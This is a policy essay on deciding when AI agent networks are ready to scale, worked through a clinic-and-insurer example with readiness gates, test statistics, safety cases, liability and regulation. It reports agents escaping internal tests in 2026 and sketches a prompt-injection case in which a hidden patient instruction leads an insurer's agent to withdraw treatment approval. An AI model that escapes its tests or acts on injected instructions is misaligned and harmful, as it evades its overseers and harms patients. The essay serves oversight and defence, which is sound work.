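A drill begins with an order, which assumes that somebody has noticed a problem. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Verma (2026) argues that detection is now the weaker part of the defence. After agents escaped from tests in the summer, AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and people cannot contain a problem they have not detected. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* similarly warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

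The events of 2026 support Verma only in part. The UK AI Security Institute ended the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to Eurasia Review. OpenAI, however, let its tests continue after the alarm in June, so better detection would not have been enough without a rule about what to do next. RAND found that companies' safety frameworks across the industry also lack a clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

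The Institute for Security and Technology's February 2026 report, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, offers a scale that could help set such thresholds. Isolated incidents in real use are level 2, consistent patterns across several deployments are level 3, and a fundamental failure of control is level 5. A single clinic would have trouble telling level 2 from level 3, because its one strange booking might be the same fault that 50 other clinics saw that week. The clinic could find out only if the others or the insurer shared their reports.

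The clinic can at least measure how quickly it detects faults. Someone outside the team plants a harmless fault in the running network, such as a fictitious patient whose appointment moves every ten minutes, and times the response from the first move instead of from the order to stop. If the staff take a day to notice and the agents take ten seconds to stop, a faster shutdown would save almost no time, and the clinic should work on its indicators first.

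## Judging whether a network is ready

By the end of a stage, the clinic has records of drill times, wrong bills and test results, and somebody has to decide whether they justify the next stage. A network is ready for a stage when the people running it have enough evidence, controls and institutional capacity for that stage, so it can be ready for 200 patients but not for 3,200.

Judging whether a network is ready involves three questions that people often conflate: whether it behaves acceptably, whether the controls work, and whether the institutions around it can cope when something goes wrong. The answers can differ. A network might make no mistakes for eight weeks while its agents hold credentials that nobody can revoke. It might also pass every drill at a clinic whose last two receptionists have just resigned, leaving no receptionists to take over if the network fails.

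### Three questions at one gate

Suppose the clinic has finished its third stage, in which the agents exchange treatment details for 50 patients, and wants to include 200. Its criteria might look like this:

| Question | Criterion | Acceptable evidence | Result that blocks the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network behave acceptably? | Bookings and bills are right at least as often as by phone | Calendar and claims records from the third stage, and simulated runs with 200 patients | One patient's record reaches the wrong party |
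| Do the controls work? | The clinic can stop every agent and end its access | A drill with the current agents, including one that ignores orders | Any credential still works after the halt |
| Can the institutions cope? | Staff can spot a fault, take over the bookings and reach the insurer | A planted fault, a morning of phone bookings and a Saturday call | Nobody at the insurer can stop its agent at the weekend |

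*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence, including tests, comparisons, expert judgement, records from real operation and explanations of how a model works internally. Tests suit the network's controls, because the clinic can order a halt at any time and check that the network stops. Judging the network's behaviour also requires records from real operation, because simulated patients don't do everything real patients do, such as dispute their bills. Expert judgement is useful for questions nobody can test, such as whether the clinic may lawfully share a diagnosis.

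A test also has to cover effects beyond the agent being attacked. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on the security of agent networks, examines whether evaluations verify an attack's effect on the whole system. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a patient's message, telling the booking agent to cancel someone else's treatment. The agent replies that it can't do that. The tester might record a pass, even though the agent has also forwarded the message to the insurer's agent, which has withdrawn approval for the treatment. The tester would find the failure only by checking the claims system.

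### What the published criteria cover

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies list prerequisites for organisations to meet before they introduce agents. Most are controls: credentials should expire when a job ends, agents should check that messages are recent and unaltered, and staff should regularly practise responding to incidents. Organisations should also use only components whose risks they fully understand and accept. The clinic can't do that for the insurer's agent without seeing the agent's model or instructions, so a strict reading of this requirement would rule out many networks that span more than one organisation.

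*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) offers a checklist of ten questions about behaviour and controls. It centres on an agent's trajectory, which is the record of its reasoning, tool use and observations. Before deployment, an organisation should record trajectories, know which failures are likely in its field and set acceptance criteria. It should also rehearse the whole job in a realistic copy of its systems, and decide which actions need human review and how to roll back. In early deployment it should monitor trajectories, collect user complaints and try to correct failing runs. Later it should turn its lessons into knowledge the agent can reuse, and report how thorough its testing was.

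The clinic would struggle with parts of this. The insurer holds its agent's trajectories and may not share them, and an agent that learns from its past work is no longer quite the agent the clinic tested. Huo and colleagues themselves ask who audits a change that an agent makes to its own behaviour.

*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) focuses more on institutions. It describes two AI tools that stalled in a large public school system. One estimated children's body measurements from photographs, and the other looked for signs of learning problems in recordings of children reading aloud. The team behind the photograph tool collected data and built an early model within two months. Getting approval and access to collect data at more schools then took over six months.

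They derived five conditions from these cases: approvals and working practices that fit the tool, access to the right data, qualified people to act on the results, funding beyond the pilot, and legal clarity. A missing condition may block deployment, limit it to a pilot, or only need monitoring. If the clinic had no legal basis for sharing treatment details, it could not move to the third stage. If it had only one spare receptionist, who could take over phone bookings for about 1,600 patients, the network would be limited to that many patients. The insurer's plan to replace its billing software next year would only need monitoring.

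Two other proposals try to cover all three questions. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) would require military AI to meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria: alignment with commanders' intentions, justified confidence, governance, data and human readiness. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) combines scores for an agent's behaviour, context (such as its instructions and tools), compliance with rules and governance.

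| Criteria | How far anyone has tested them | Whether they cover networks |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | Official advice, with no trial reported | Partly, for example in the checks on messages |
| Huo and colleagues | Proposed | Mainly single agents |
| Legara and colleagues | Drawn from two cases and not validated on others | No, the cases involved separate tools |
| Browne and Bailey | Proposed | No, they assess single AI systems |
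| Bousetouane | One trial with 12 setups | No, each setup had a single agent |

None of these works reports a trial on a network whose agents have different owners. A broader principle, sometimes called validated deployment, would match the criteria to an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do. That seems right, but each deployer would still have to set the numerical thresholds.

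### Why a single score misleads

Suppose the clinic scores 98 for behaviour, 95 for controls and 20 for institutions, because it has nobody to answer the phone if the agents stop. The average is 71, so the network would go ahead if the pass mark were 70.

Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the company behind the scoring tool, uses a geometric mean instead. With four scores, this is the fourth root of their product. A low score then reduces the result more. The clinic's three scores would give (98 × 95 × 20)^(1/3), or about 57, and the clinic would fail.

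High scores can still hide a low one. In his trial, two setups both came out at 80.00:

| Setup | Behaviour | Context | Compliance | Governance | Result on unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, weak model | 52 | 92 | 92 | 93 | Fail |
| Finance, mid-sized model | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | Pass |

An ordinary average would have scored the failing setup higher, at 82.3 to 80.5, because good paperwork would have offset the agent's poor results on almost half its behaviour score.

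Bousetouane's remedy is a hard block, which caps the total score below the review threshold if an agent has a critical defect, such as a serious safety failure. The idea is sensible, but his trial gives no evidence that it helps. All six blocked setups had already scored below the cap, so the block changed none of the totals. The trial was also small, and the same tool produced both the scores and the final tests.

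The clinic does better to keep three separate results and require a pass on each. Separate results also show what to fix, whereas a total of 57 could mean that the clinic needs either a better agent or another receptionist.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a network gets through *n* independent trials without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance.

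30,000 trials without a serious failure support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. That still allows up to 100 serious failures a day at a million transactions a day, or about one every two months at the clinic's 160 bookings a day. The true rate could be much lower, but there are too few trials to establish that.

One failure in the series raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the clinic would need some 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If it repairs the fault, it should start counting again and also report the series that failed. With a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about one in twenty series of 30,000 trials will have no failures by chance, so a team that keeps making trivial changes and retesting will eventually get a series without failures.

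All this assumes that the trials are independent, and transactions in one network aren't. The clinic's simulated test plan has 130 runs with 300 patients in each. If all 39,000 patients counted as separate trials, a test with no failures would put the failure rate below 1 in 13,000. But the patients in a run share a calendar, and if it breaks, they may all fail together. In that case the clinic has only 130 independent trials, and up to 2.3% of runs could still fail.

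Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If there are *N* patients in groups of *m*, and the correlation between patients in the same group is *ρ*, then

effective number of trials = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

| Correlation within a run | Effective trials | 95% upper bound on failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (patients fail independently) | 39,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 0.01 | about 9,800 | 1 in 3,300 |
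| 0.1 | about 1,260 | 1 in 420 |
| 1 (all fail or none do) | 130 | 1 in 43 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the evidence by three-quarters. The clinic can't estimate the correlation from clean results, because they contain no failures to compare. It could estimate it from milder errors, such as late confirmations, or assume the worst and count each run as one observation.

Even 130 may be too high. The insurer's agent fails and comes back with a different model in only 20 of the runs, so the bound for faults caused by that change is about 14% of runs. If the agent misreads a form that no test included, none of the runs will reveal the fault.

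Showing that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails would take 30,000 clean runs, or about 180 million model calls. That is 230 times the clinic's whole test plan. Since the clinic can't do that many runs, it needs an argument that combines the tests with other evidence.

### A safety case for the clinic

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and others, such as the car industry, have since adopted it. For the gate between 50 and 200 patients, the clinic might argue:

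1. Serious faults are uncommon. The evidence is 130 clean simulated runs and eight weeks with 50 patients.
2. Staff notice a serious fault within an hour. The evidence is how quickly they found faults that an outsider planted in the running network.
3. They can then stop the agents and repair the calendar. The evidence is the latest stand-down drill and a practice repair.
4. Two hundred patients make about ten bookings a day, so a fault that lasts an hour affects about one of them.

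Therefore it is acceptably safe to connect 200 patients for four weeks, as long as neither agent changes.

This argument can hold with a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 because the clinic catches faults while they are small. But it depends on all four premises. The fourth is arithmetic, but the first three are uncertain. If the clinic is 95% confident in each of those three, given that the earlier ones hold, it should be about 0.95³, or 86%, confident in all three. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the same rule of probability to combine guarantees from separate layers of protection around an agent. They say that extending their method to several agents remains to be done.

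The second premise is the weakest. The planted faults moved appointments, which anyone looking at the calendar could see. Suppose instead that the insurer's agent starts sending patients' treatment details to another clinic. The calendar looks normal, so nobody notices. After four weeks, details from about 200 bookings have leaked instead of one, and stopping the agents won't undo the leak. Safety engineers call an objection like this a defeater. The evidence in the case is still true, but it no longer supports the conclusion.

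The clinic could ask the insurer for a daily list of everyone who received its patients' data. It could also add fictitious patients whose details should reach only one agent, and check whether the list shows anyone else receiving them. If these checks reveal a leak within a day, the damage falls to about ten bookings. If the insurer refuses to provide the list, the clinic should take treatment details out of the network before it adds any patients.

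The first premise has a problem too. Feakins and colleagues complain that many safety cases for AI amount to a developer testing a finished system and finding nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights only add to that. The clinic could strengthen its case with a design decision, such as a calendar that blocks double-booking whatever the agents request.

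Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Greenblatt, a critic they discuss, thinks that writing safety cases distorts people's thinking and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. He has a point, because someone whose job is to argue that a network is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The clinic can reduce this danger by starting the safety case before the first patient joins and paying somebody to argue against it.

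A manager might also sign a safety case that an AI system wrote and nobody understood. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. Before a drill, for example, the practice manager could write down which tasks will still be running ten seconds after the order to stop. If she gets most of them wrong, she isn't ready to approve the next stage, however good the document is.

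Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent. They designed tests of understanding but had not yet given them to anyone. They found that developers of the leading models don't supply safety cases for customers to build on, so the clinic would have to write its own safety case without one for the model its agent runs on.

### Who should judge

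The clinic knows its own staff and systems best, but it loses money when a stage takes longer. Legara and colleagues recommend a mixed team of technical leads, compliance experts, frontline staff and an external reviewer. The team should assess the institution before a pilot and again at every later gate. This would work well for the clinic's phone lines and receptionists but badly for the insurer's agent, which the team can't inspect.

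An auditor could inspect both organisations under a confidentiality agreement. Audits are especially good for testing controls, because an auditor can order a halt without warning and then check whether the old credentials still work. However, whoever pays the auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. Auditors also depend on what companies show them. If METR's investigators had stopped after the first transcripts OpenAI selected, they could have reached an honest but wrong conclusion. Hammond and colleagues point out that commercial secrecy can also make it hard for companies to test their agents together.

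A regulator with reports from 1,000 clinics could spot a shared fault even if each clinic's safety case looked sound. But if each clinic had five gates and each gate took two days to review, reviewing them all would take 10,000 days, or about a year's work for 45 people.

It would make sense to divide the job of judging readiness. The clinic could judge the stages whose errors it can reverse, with a doctor from another practice making the final decision. An independent auditor should approve the exchange of treatment details, because a leak harms patients permanently and the clinic can't check the insurer's side. A regulator with the legal power to do so could assess the insurer's agent once on behalf of every clinic that connects to it. Whoever decides must be able to say no without losing money or a client.

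### When nobody can meet the criteria

Strict criteria might be impossible to meet. The Australian Signals Directorate says that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough. If no network can pass, the criteria amount to a ban, and patients are left with a phone service that also makes mistakes. Staff who think the criteria are unreasonable may also treat them as a formality.

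Browne and Bailey accept that complete confidence is impossible. They ask for confidence that the evidence justifies for a particular use, so an error rate of 5% might be tolerable in a system that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends classifying agents' actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. The clinic's criteria could scale in the same way (these rates are illustrative):

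| What the agent does | If it goes wrong | Tolerable failure rate | Clean independent trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a booking for a receptionist to approve | The receptionist rejects it | 1 in 50 | 150 |
| Makes the booking itself | A patient may waste a journey | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| Sends treatment details to the insurer | A stranger may learn a diagnosis | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

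The clinic could meet the first two standards within months. It has no realistic way to collect 300,000 independent trials, and scaling the criteria doesn't change that. The clinic could instead change the action, so that an ordinary program sends a fixed treatment code to an address the agent can't alter. It would then have far less to prove about the agent. If that isn't possible, it should keep phoning the insurer about treatments.

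This approach gives the clinic an incentive to call its actions harmless. Moving an appointment is easy to reverse for a patient with a sore knee, but it could be disastrous for one whose cancer scan slips by two months. Small harms also add up. At 160 bookings a day, a failure rate of 1 in 500 means a wrong booking about every three days. The clinic should therefore classify each action by the worst harm it could do to any patient, and someone outside the project should check the classification. The agents should have no say in it, and the Australian Signals Directorate likewise wants designers or operators, rather than the agents, to decide which actions need human approval.

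## Who can set the pace when no one is in charge

The clinic can refuse to enter its next stage, but it can't make the insurer, the other clinics or its patients' agents wait. Nobody has authority over all of them. But several parties can each withhold something, and together they determine how fast agent networks spread.

### What each party can hold back

| Party | What it can hold back | What it can't prevent |
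|---|---|---|
| A deployer, such as the clinic | Its own agents' tasks, access and numbers | Strangers' agents using its public web page |
| A platform, such as a booking marketplace | Membership, and what members' agents may do there | Members leaving for a laxer platform |
| A model developer | Access to its models and their riskier capabilities | Customers switching to another developer, or running models they have already downloaded |
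| A government | Whatever it makes unlawful | Conduct abroad, and harm that comes before the law does |

A platform is especially useful against collusion. As Reid and colleagues point out, collusion usually benefits the organisations whose agents collude and harms their customers. Two clinics whose agents have drifted to the same high fee have little reason to investigate. A marketplace can require both to share their monitoring data, and it can suspend agents whose prices keep moving together. It can also make its members test their agents jointly, which no member can do alone because it lacks access to the others' agents.

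A large business partner has similar power. An insurer that deals with 1,000 clinics could refuse to connect any clinic that hasn't passed a stand-down drill, and would need only a contract to do so. But the insurer would choose the pace that suits it. If faster approvals save the insurer money while the clinics pay for the spare receptionists, the insurer will probably want to go faster than the clinics do.

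A model developer can affect every deployer at once by withholding a capability. But it knows little about how each customer uses its model and can't easily tell, for example, whether a clinic still has staff to answer the phone.

### Gaps that nobody fills

These powers don't extend to open environments, where agents interact without common rules. Reid and colleagues identify several jobs there that no existing party can do.

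Technical standards exist for giving AI agents identities that strangers can trust, but there is no widely trusted issuer. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, began issuing the certificates that browsers use to check which site they have reached. An AI company can issue identities to its own agents, but it has no incentive to do the same for agents that people run on their own computers. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult, because nobody can notify everyone who might rely on it.

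Without identities, reputations are easy to fake through a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Security researchers who studied Moltbook, the social network for agents, found only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. If the clinic trusted any agent with 50 good reviews, one person's agents could write all 50.

Nobody can order a halt across platforms. Suppose a popular directory of agent tools starts distributing a malicious one, and agents on six platforms install it. Each operator can stop its own agents, but the operators have no forum for agreeing on a joint halt. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator whose halt interrupted other people's business. Since no operator sees traffic on all six platforms, the first to notice the problem may not realise that the others have it too.

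Private companies can fill some of these gaps. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets shops and banks recognise that an agent, rather than the cardholder, is making a purchase. A payment network could use this to refuse agents that don't identify themselves, but that wouldn't help with a clinic that takes bookings without payment.

Reid and colleagues expect this infrastructure to be cheaper to build now than after agents operate at scale. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise trusted identities, but none has taken on the job. The lack of such a body is a good reason to go slowly in open environments, but a weaker reason to delay connecting a clinic and an insurer that already know each other and have a contract.

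### Why careful suppliers may lose

Even a supplier that wants to be careful may not be able to afford it. Suppose two companies sell booking agents to clinics, and one of them runs safety checks that cost 10 per sale. The numbers are invented:

| Per sale | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of providing the agent | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of checks | 0 | 10 |
| Expected harm to patients | 20 | 5 |
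| Total cost to everyone | 70 | 65 |

The checked agent is better for society by 5 per sale. But clinics can't see the checks, and both agents do equally well in a demonstration. The careless supplier can charge 50, while the careful one has to charge 60 to cover its costs. Clinics buy the cheaper agent, and the careful supplier either drops its checks or goes out of business.

Tomašev and colleagues call this adverse selection and warn that it could start a race to the bottom. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so people with good cars stop selling them.

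If suppliers have to pay for the harm their agents cause, the careless supplier has to charge 70 and the careful one 65. The checks cost 10 and save 15, so even a supplier that cares only about profit will run them. Buyers don't need to see the checks, because the price already reflects them.

### Liability, certification, insurance and entry conditions

That result depends on victims being able to prove who harmed them. If they can do so in a fraction *q* of cases, the checks save the supplier 15*q*, which exceeds their cost of 10 only if *q* is above two-thirds. The same problem arises if a supplier goes bankrupt before it has paid. A small company that could pay for only half the harm it caused would spend 10 on checks to save 7.5.

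Responsibility is easiest to prove when only one company and one agent are involved. In November 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and a tribunal ruled in 2024 that the airline was bound by the offer, as *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* recounts. Blame would be harder to assign if 60 patients' agents each held a few extra appointments and another patient couldn't get one. No single agent would have caused the shortage, and each owner could say that the appointments would have run out even without their agent.

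Tomašev and colleagues think company law offers a model, since courts can hold a firm liable as a whole without working out which employee was at fault. A network with many owners isn't a firm, but an agent market could imitate one by compensating the patient itself and then recovering the money from its members under rules they agreed to when they joined. This wouldn't work for agents that meet on the open web.

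Certification addresses the other cause of the problem: buyers can't see whether a supplier has checked its agent. If the clinic has to compensate its patients for harm, it should be willing to pay up to 15 more for an agent it knows the supplier has checked. If it doesn't have to compensate them, a certificate gives it no financial reason to buy the safer agent. Certification therefore works best with liability or a rule that bars uncertified agents.

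A certificate can also go out of date when a supplier changes its model, so Tomašev and colleagues want regular recertification. They discuss "regulatory markets", in which licensed private bodies compete to certify companies against public goals. Competition could make certifiers efficient, but it could make them lenient too, since their clients want to pass. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a similar arrangement in which certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but it could give them less reason to stay careful afterwards. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would make it easier to hold lenient auditors to account.

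Insurers could limit the use of risky agents by charging more to cover them and refusing to cover agents without basic controls. To set prices well, they need loss data, which is scarce. Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 bookings and receives two claims of $50,000. Its best estimate of the average loss is $5 per booking, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about $0.60 to $18. Charging $18 will drive away careful suppliers, while charging $0.60 may bankrupt the insurer. Correlated failures make this worse, because 1,000 clinics that use the same model could all make claims on the same day.

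The operator of an agent market can also set conditions for entry. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. The bond has to be large if cheating is hard to detect. If an agent could gain $500 by cheating and had a 10% chance of getting caught, a bond below $5,000 wouldn't deter it. A large hospital could easily afford that for each of its agents, but a clinic with one doctor might not be able to.

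The operator could also charge for behaviour that burdens others. If holding an appointment slot cost $2, an agent that held slots at five clinics would pay $10. A patient who needed five appointments would pay the same, so such charges need exceptions and somebody to decide on them.

All these conditions give power to whoever runs the market. If the largest insurer ran it, for example, it could keep smaller insurers out in the name of safety by setting the bond at $50,000. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this kind of capture but leave open how to keep the people in charge accountable. At a minimum, members should be able to appeal to someone who doesn't work for the operator, and to take their certificates and records with them if they leave.

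### What the law reaches

Most current and planned laws apply to the developers of powerful models, or to single AI systems:

| Rule | Status | Main subject | Does it reach interactions between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforcement powers apply from August 2026 | Models and their developers | Only as part of one model's risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Single AI systems | Not directly |
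| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Not directly |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Not directly |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar, with independent audits | Not directly |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | Partly |
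| US work on agent standards | Voluntary and unfinished | Security, identity and communication | Yes, but it binds nobody |

The RAISE Act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Buying an ordinary AI application doesn't by itself subject a business to these duties, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so the law wouldn't cover the clinic.

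Large developers, however, can't develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). These summaries are useful because OpenAI's agents escaped from internal tests rather than from a product. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.6% of that revenue.

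The law could cover some network failures. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's own model would "materially contribute" to serious harm. A disaster involving many agents might qualify if one developer's model played a large part. But if a thousand personal agents running on different models emptied the clinic's calendar, no single model would have contributed much, and the harm would fall far short of a catastrophe.

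The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and to have its developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. This strong power over models doesn't extend to who connects agents to whom. The Act's separate duties for high-risk uses would apply to a system that sets health insurance prices, but probably not to a simple booking agent. An amendment that took effect in July postponed those duties, according to the law journal article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

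The voluntary schemes come closer to addressing agent networks. Reid and colleagues list Singapore's framework among guidance for single agents, but they also draw on it when they advise organisations to map the data that will pass between agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards in 2026. It could eventually supply the common identity formats that open environments lack, though these would help only if people adopted them.

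Congress may change the American rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would cover only developers above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its two sponsors published an outline that would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats won both chambers that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a business group's proposal to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

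The bill also preserves state rules for people who deploy or use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and this less prominent provision may matter more for agent networks. A law on when clinics may connect their agents would be a rule for deployers, so states could probably still pass one. The governors want a similar division, in which Washington handles national and international risks and states govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

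States can also use this freedom to regulate less. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed many safety and testing requirements. State rules are also hard to apply to agent networks, because a patient, her clinic and her insurer's agent may be in three different states.

### Voluntary commitments

After the summer's escapes, some AI companies promised to hold themselves back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. According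 to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Embedded evaluators could help when outsiders can't see a company's safety checks. If evaluators confirm that a company spends 10 per sale on safety, its customers and rivals have more reason to believe it. Evaluators could also follow a problem as it develops, whereas METR's investigators arrived only after the attack on Hugging Face. But a company that invites evaluators in can limit what they see or ask them to leave. The evaluators would also learn little about what happens after a thousand clinics connect the company's model to other companies' agents.

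On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and it has no legal force. It might still matter if customers or investors punish a company for breaking it, but they would first have to find out about the breach. A company under financial pressure has the same reason to cut back on checks as the careful supplier in the example.

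Neither Amodei's three steps nor the accord limits how quickly organisations connect agents. They mainly concern how companies develop and control powerful models.

### Slowing development or slowing integration

Slowing development delays more capable models, while slowing integration means organisations take longer to connect agents and depend on them, whatever the models can do. If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, clinics could still connect all their existing agents by the end of the week. Models could also improve rapidly while the clinic spent a year in its second stage.

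The two do affect each other, because a partner's new model can make the clinic's network more powerful without adding any connections. Slower development would make such updates less frequent and give people more time to test each one.

A stronger argument against slowing integration is that it would sacrifice benefits, most of which come from use. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence of the size of the loss. Some loss is plausible, though, because a hospital that connects its agents a year later gets a year less use out of them.

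Others fear that slowing down would concentrate power. If today's leading developers agreed on a common pace, they would also be agreeing to limit competition among themselves, and they might keep newcomers out. Rules on integration can have a similar effect because they impose fixed costs. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a warning from CCIA president Matt Schruers that inconsistent state rules would burden small businesses most and could lead some services to leave certain states. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as New York does with its revenue threshold.

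Moving fast can also concentrate power. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable agents win better deals, and their owners spend the profits on more computing power. In one study they cite, stronger agents got significantly better outcomes in negotiations, but the rest of the loop is a prediction. The fear of concentrated power is therefore a reason to look closely at who would control a slowdown, but it doesn't show that going faster is safer.

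The argument about foreign rivals applies mainly to development. If American companies paused and Chinese companies didn't, the Chinese companies could catch up or take the lead, and a government might reasonably worry about the military consequences. This rivalry is presumably one reason Amodei's plan includes global cooperation. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. The United States and China agreed that month to set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but neither is an agreement to slow down.

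Slower integration at home would help a rival far less than slower development would. If an American clinic spends eight weeks checking bills for 50 patients, a Chinese developer gains no capability. But a country that delayed adoption everywhere for years could fall behind economically, and its defenders could be slow to use agents against attackers who face no delay. This is a reason to set the pace separately for each use, letting hospitals' security teams move sooner than their billing departments.
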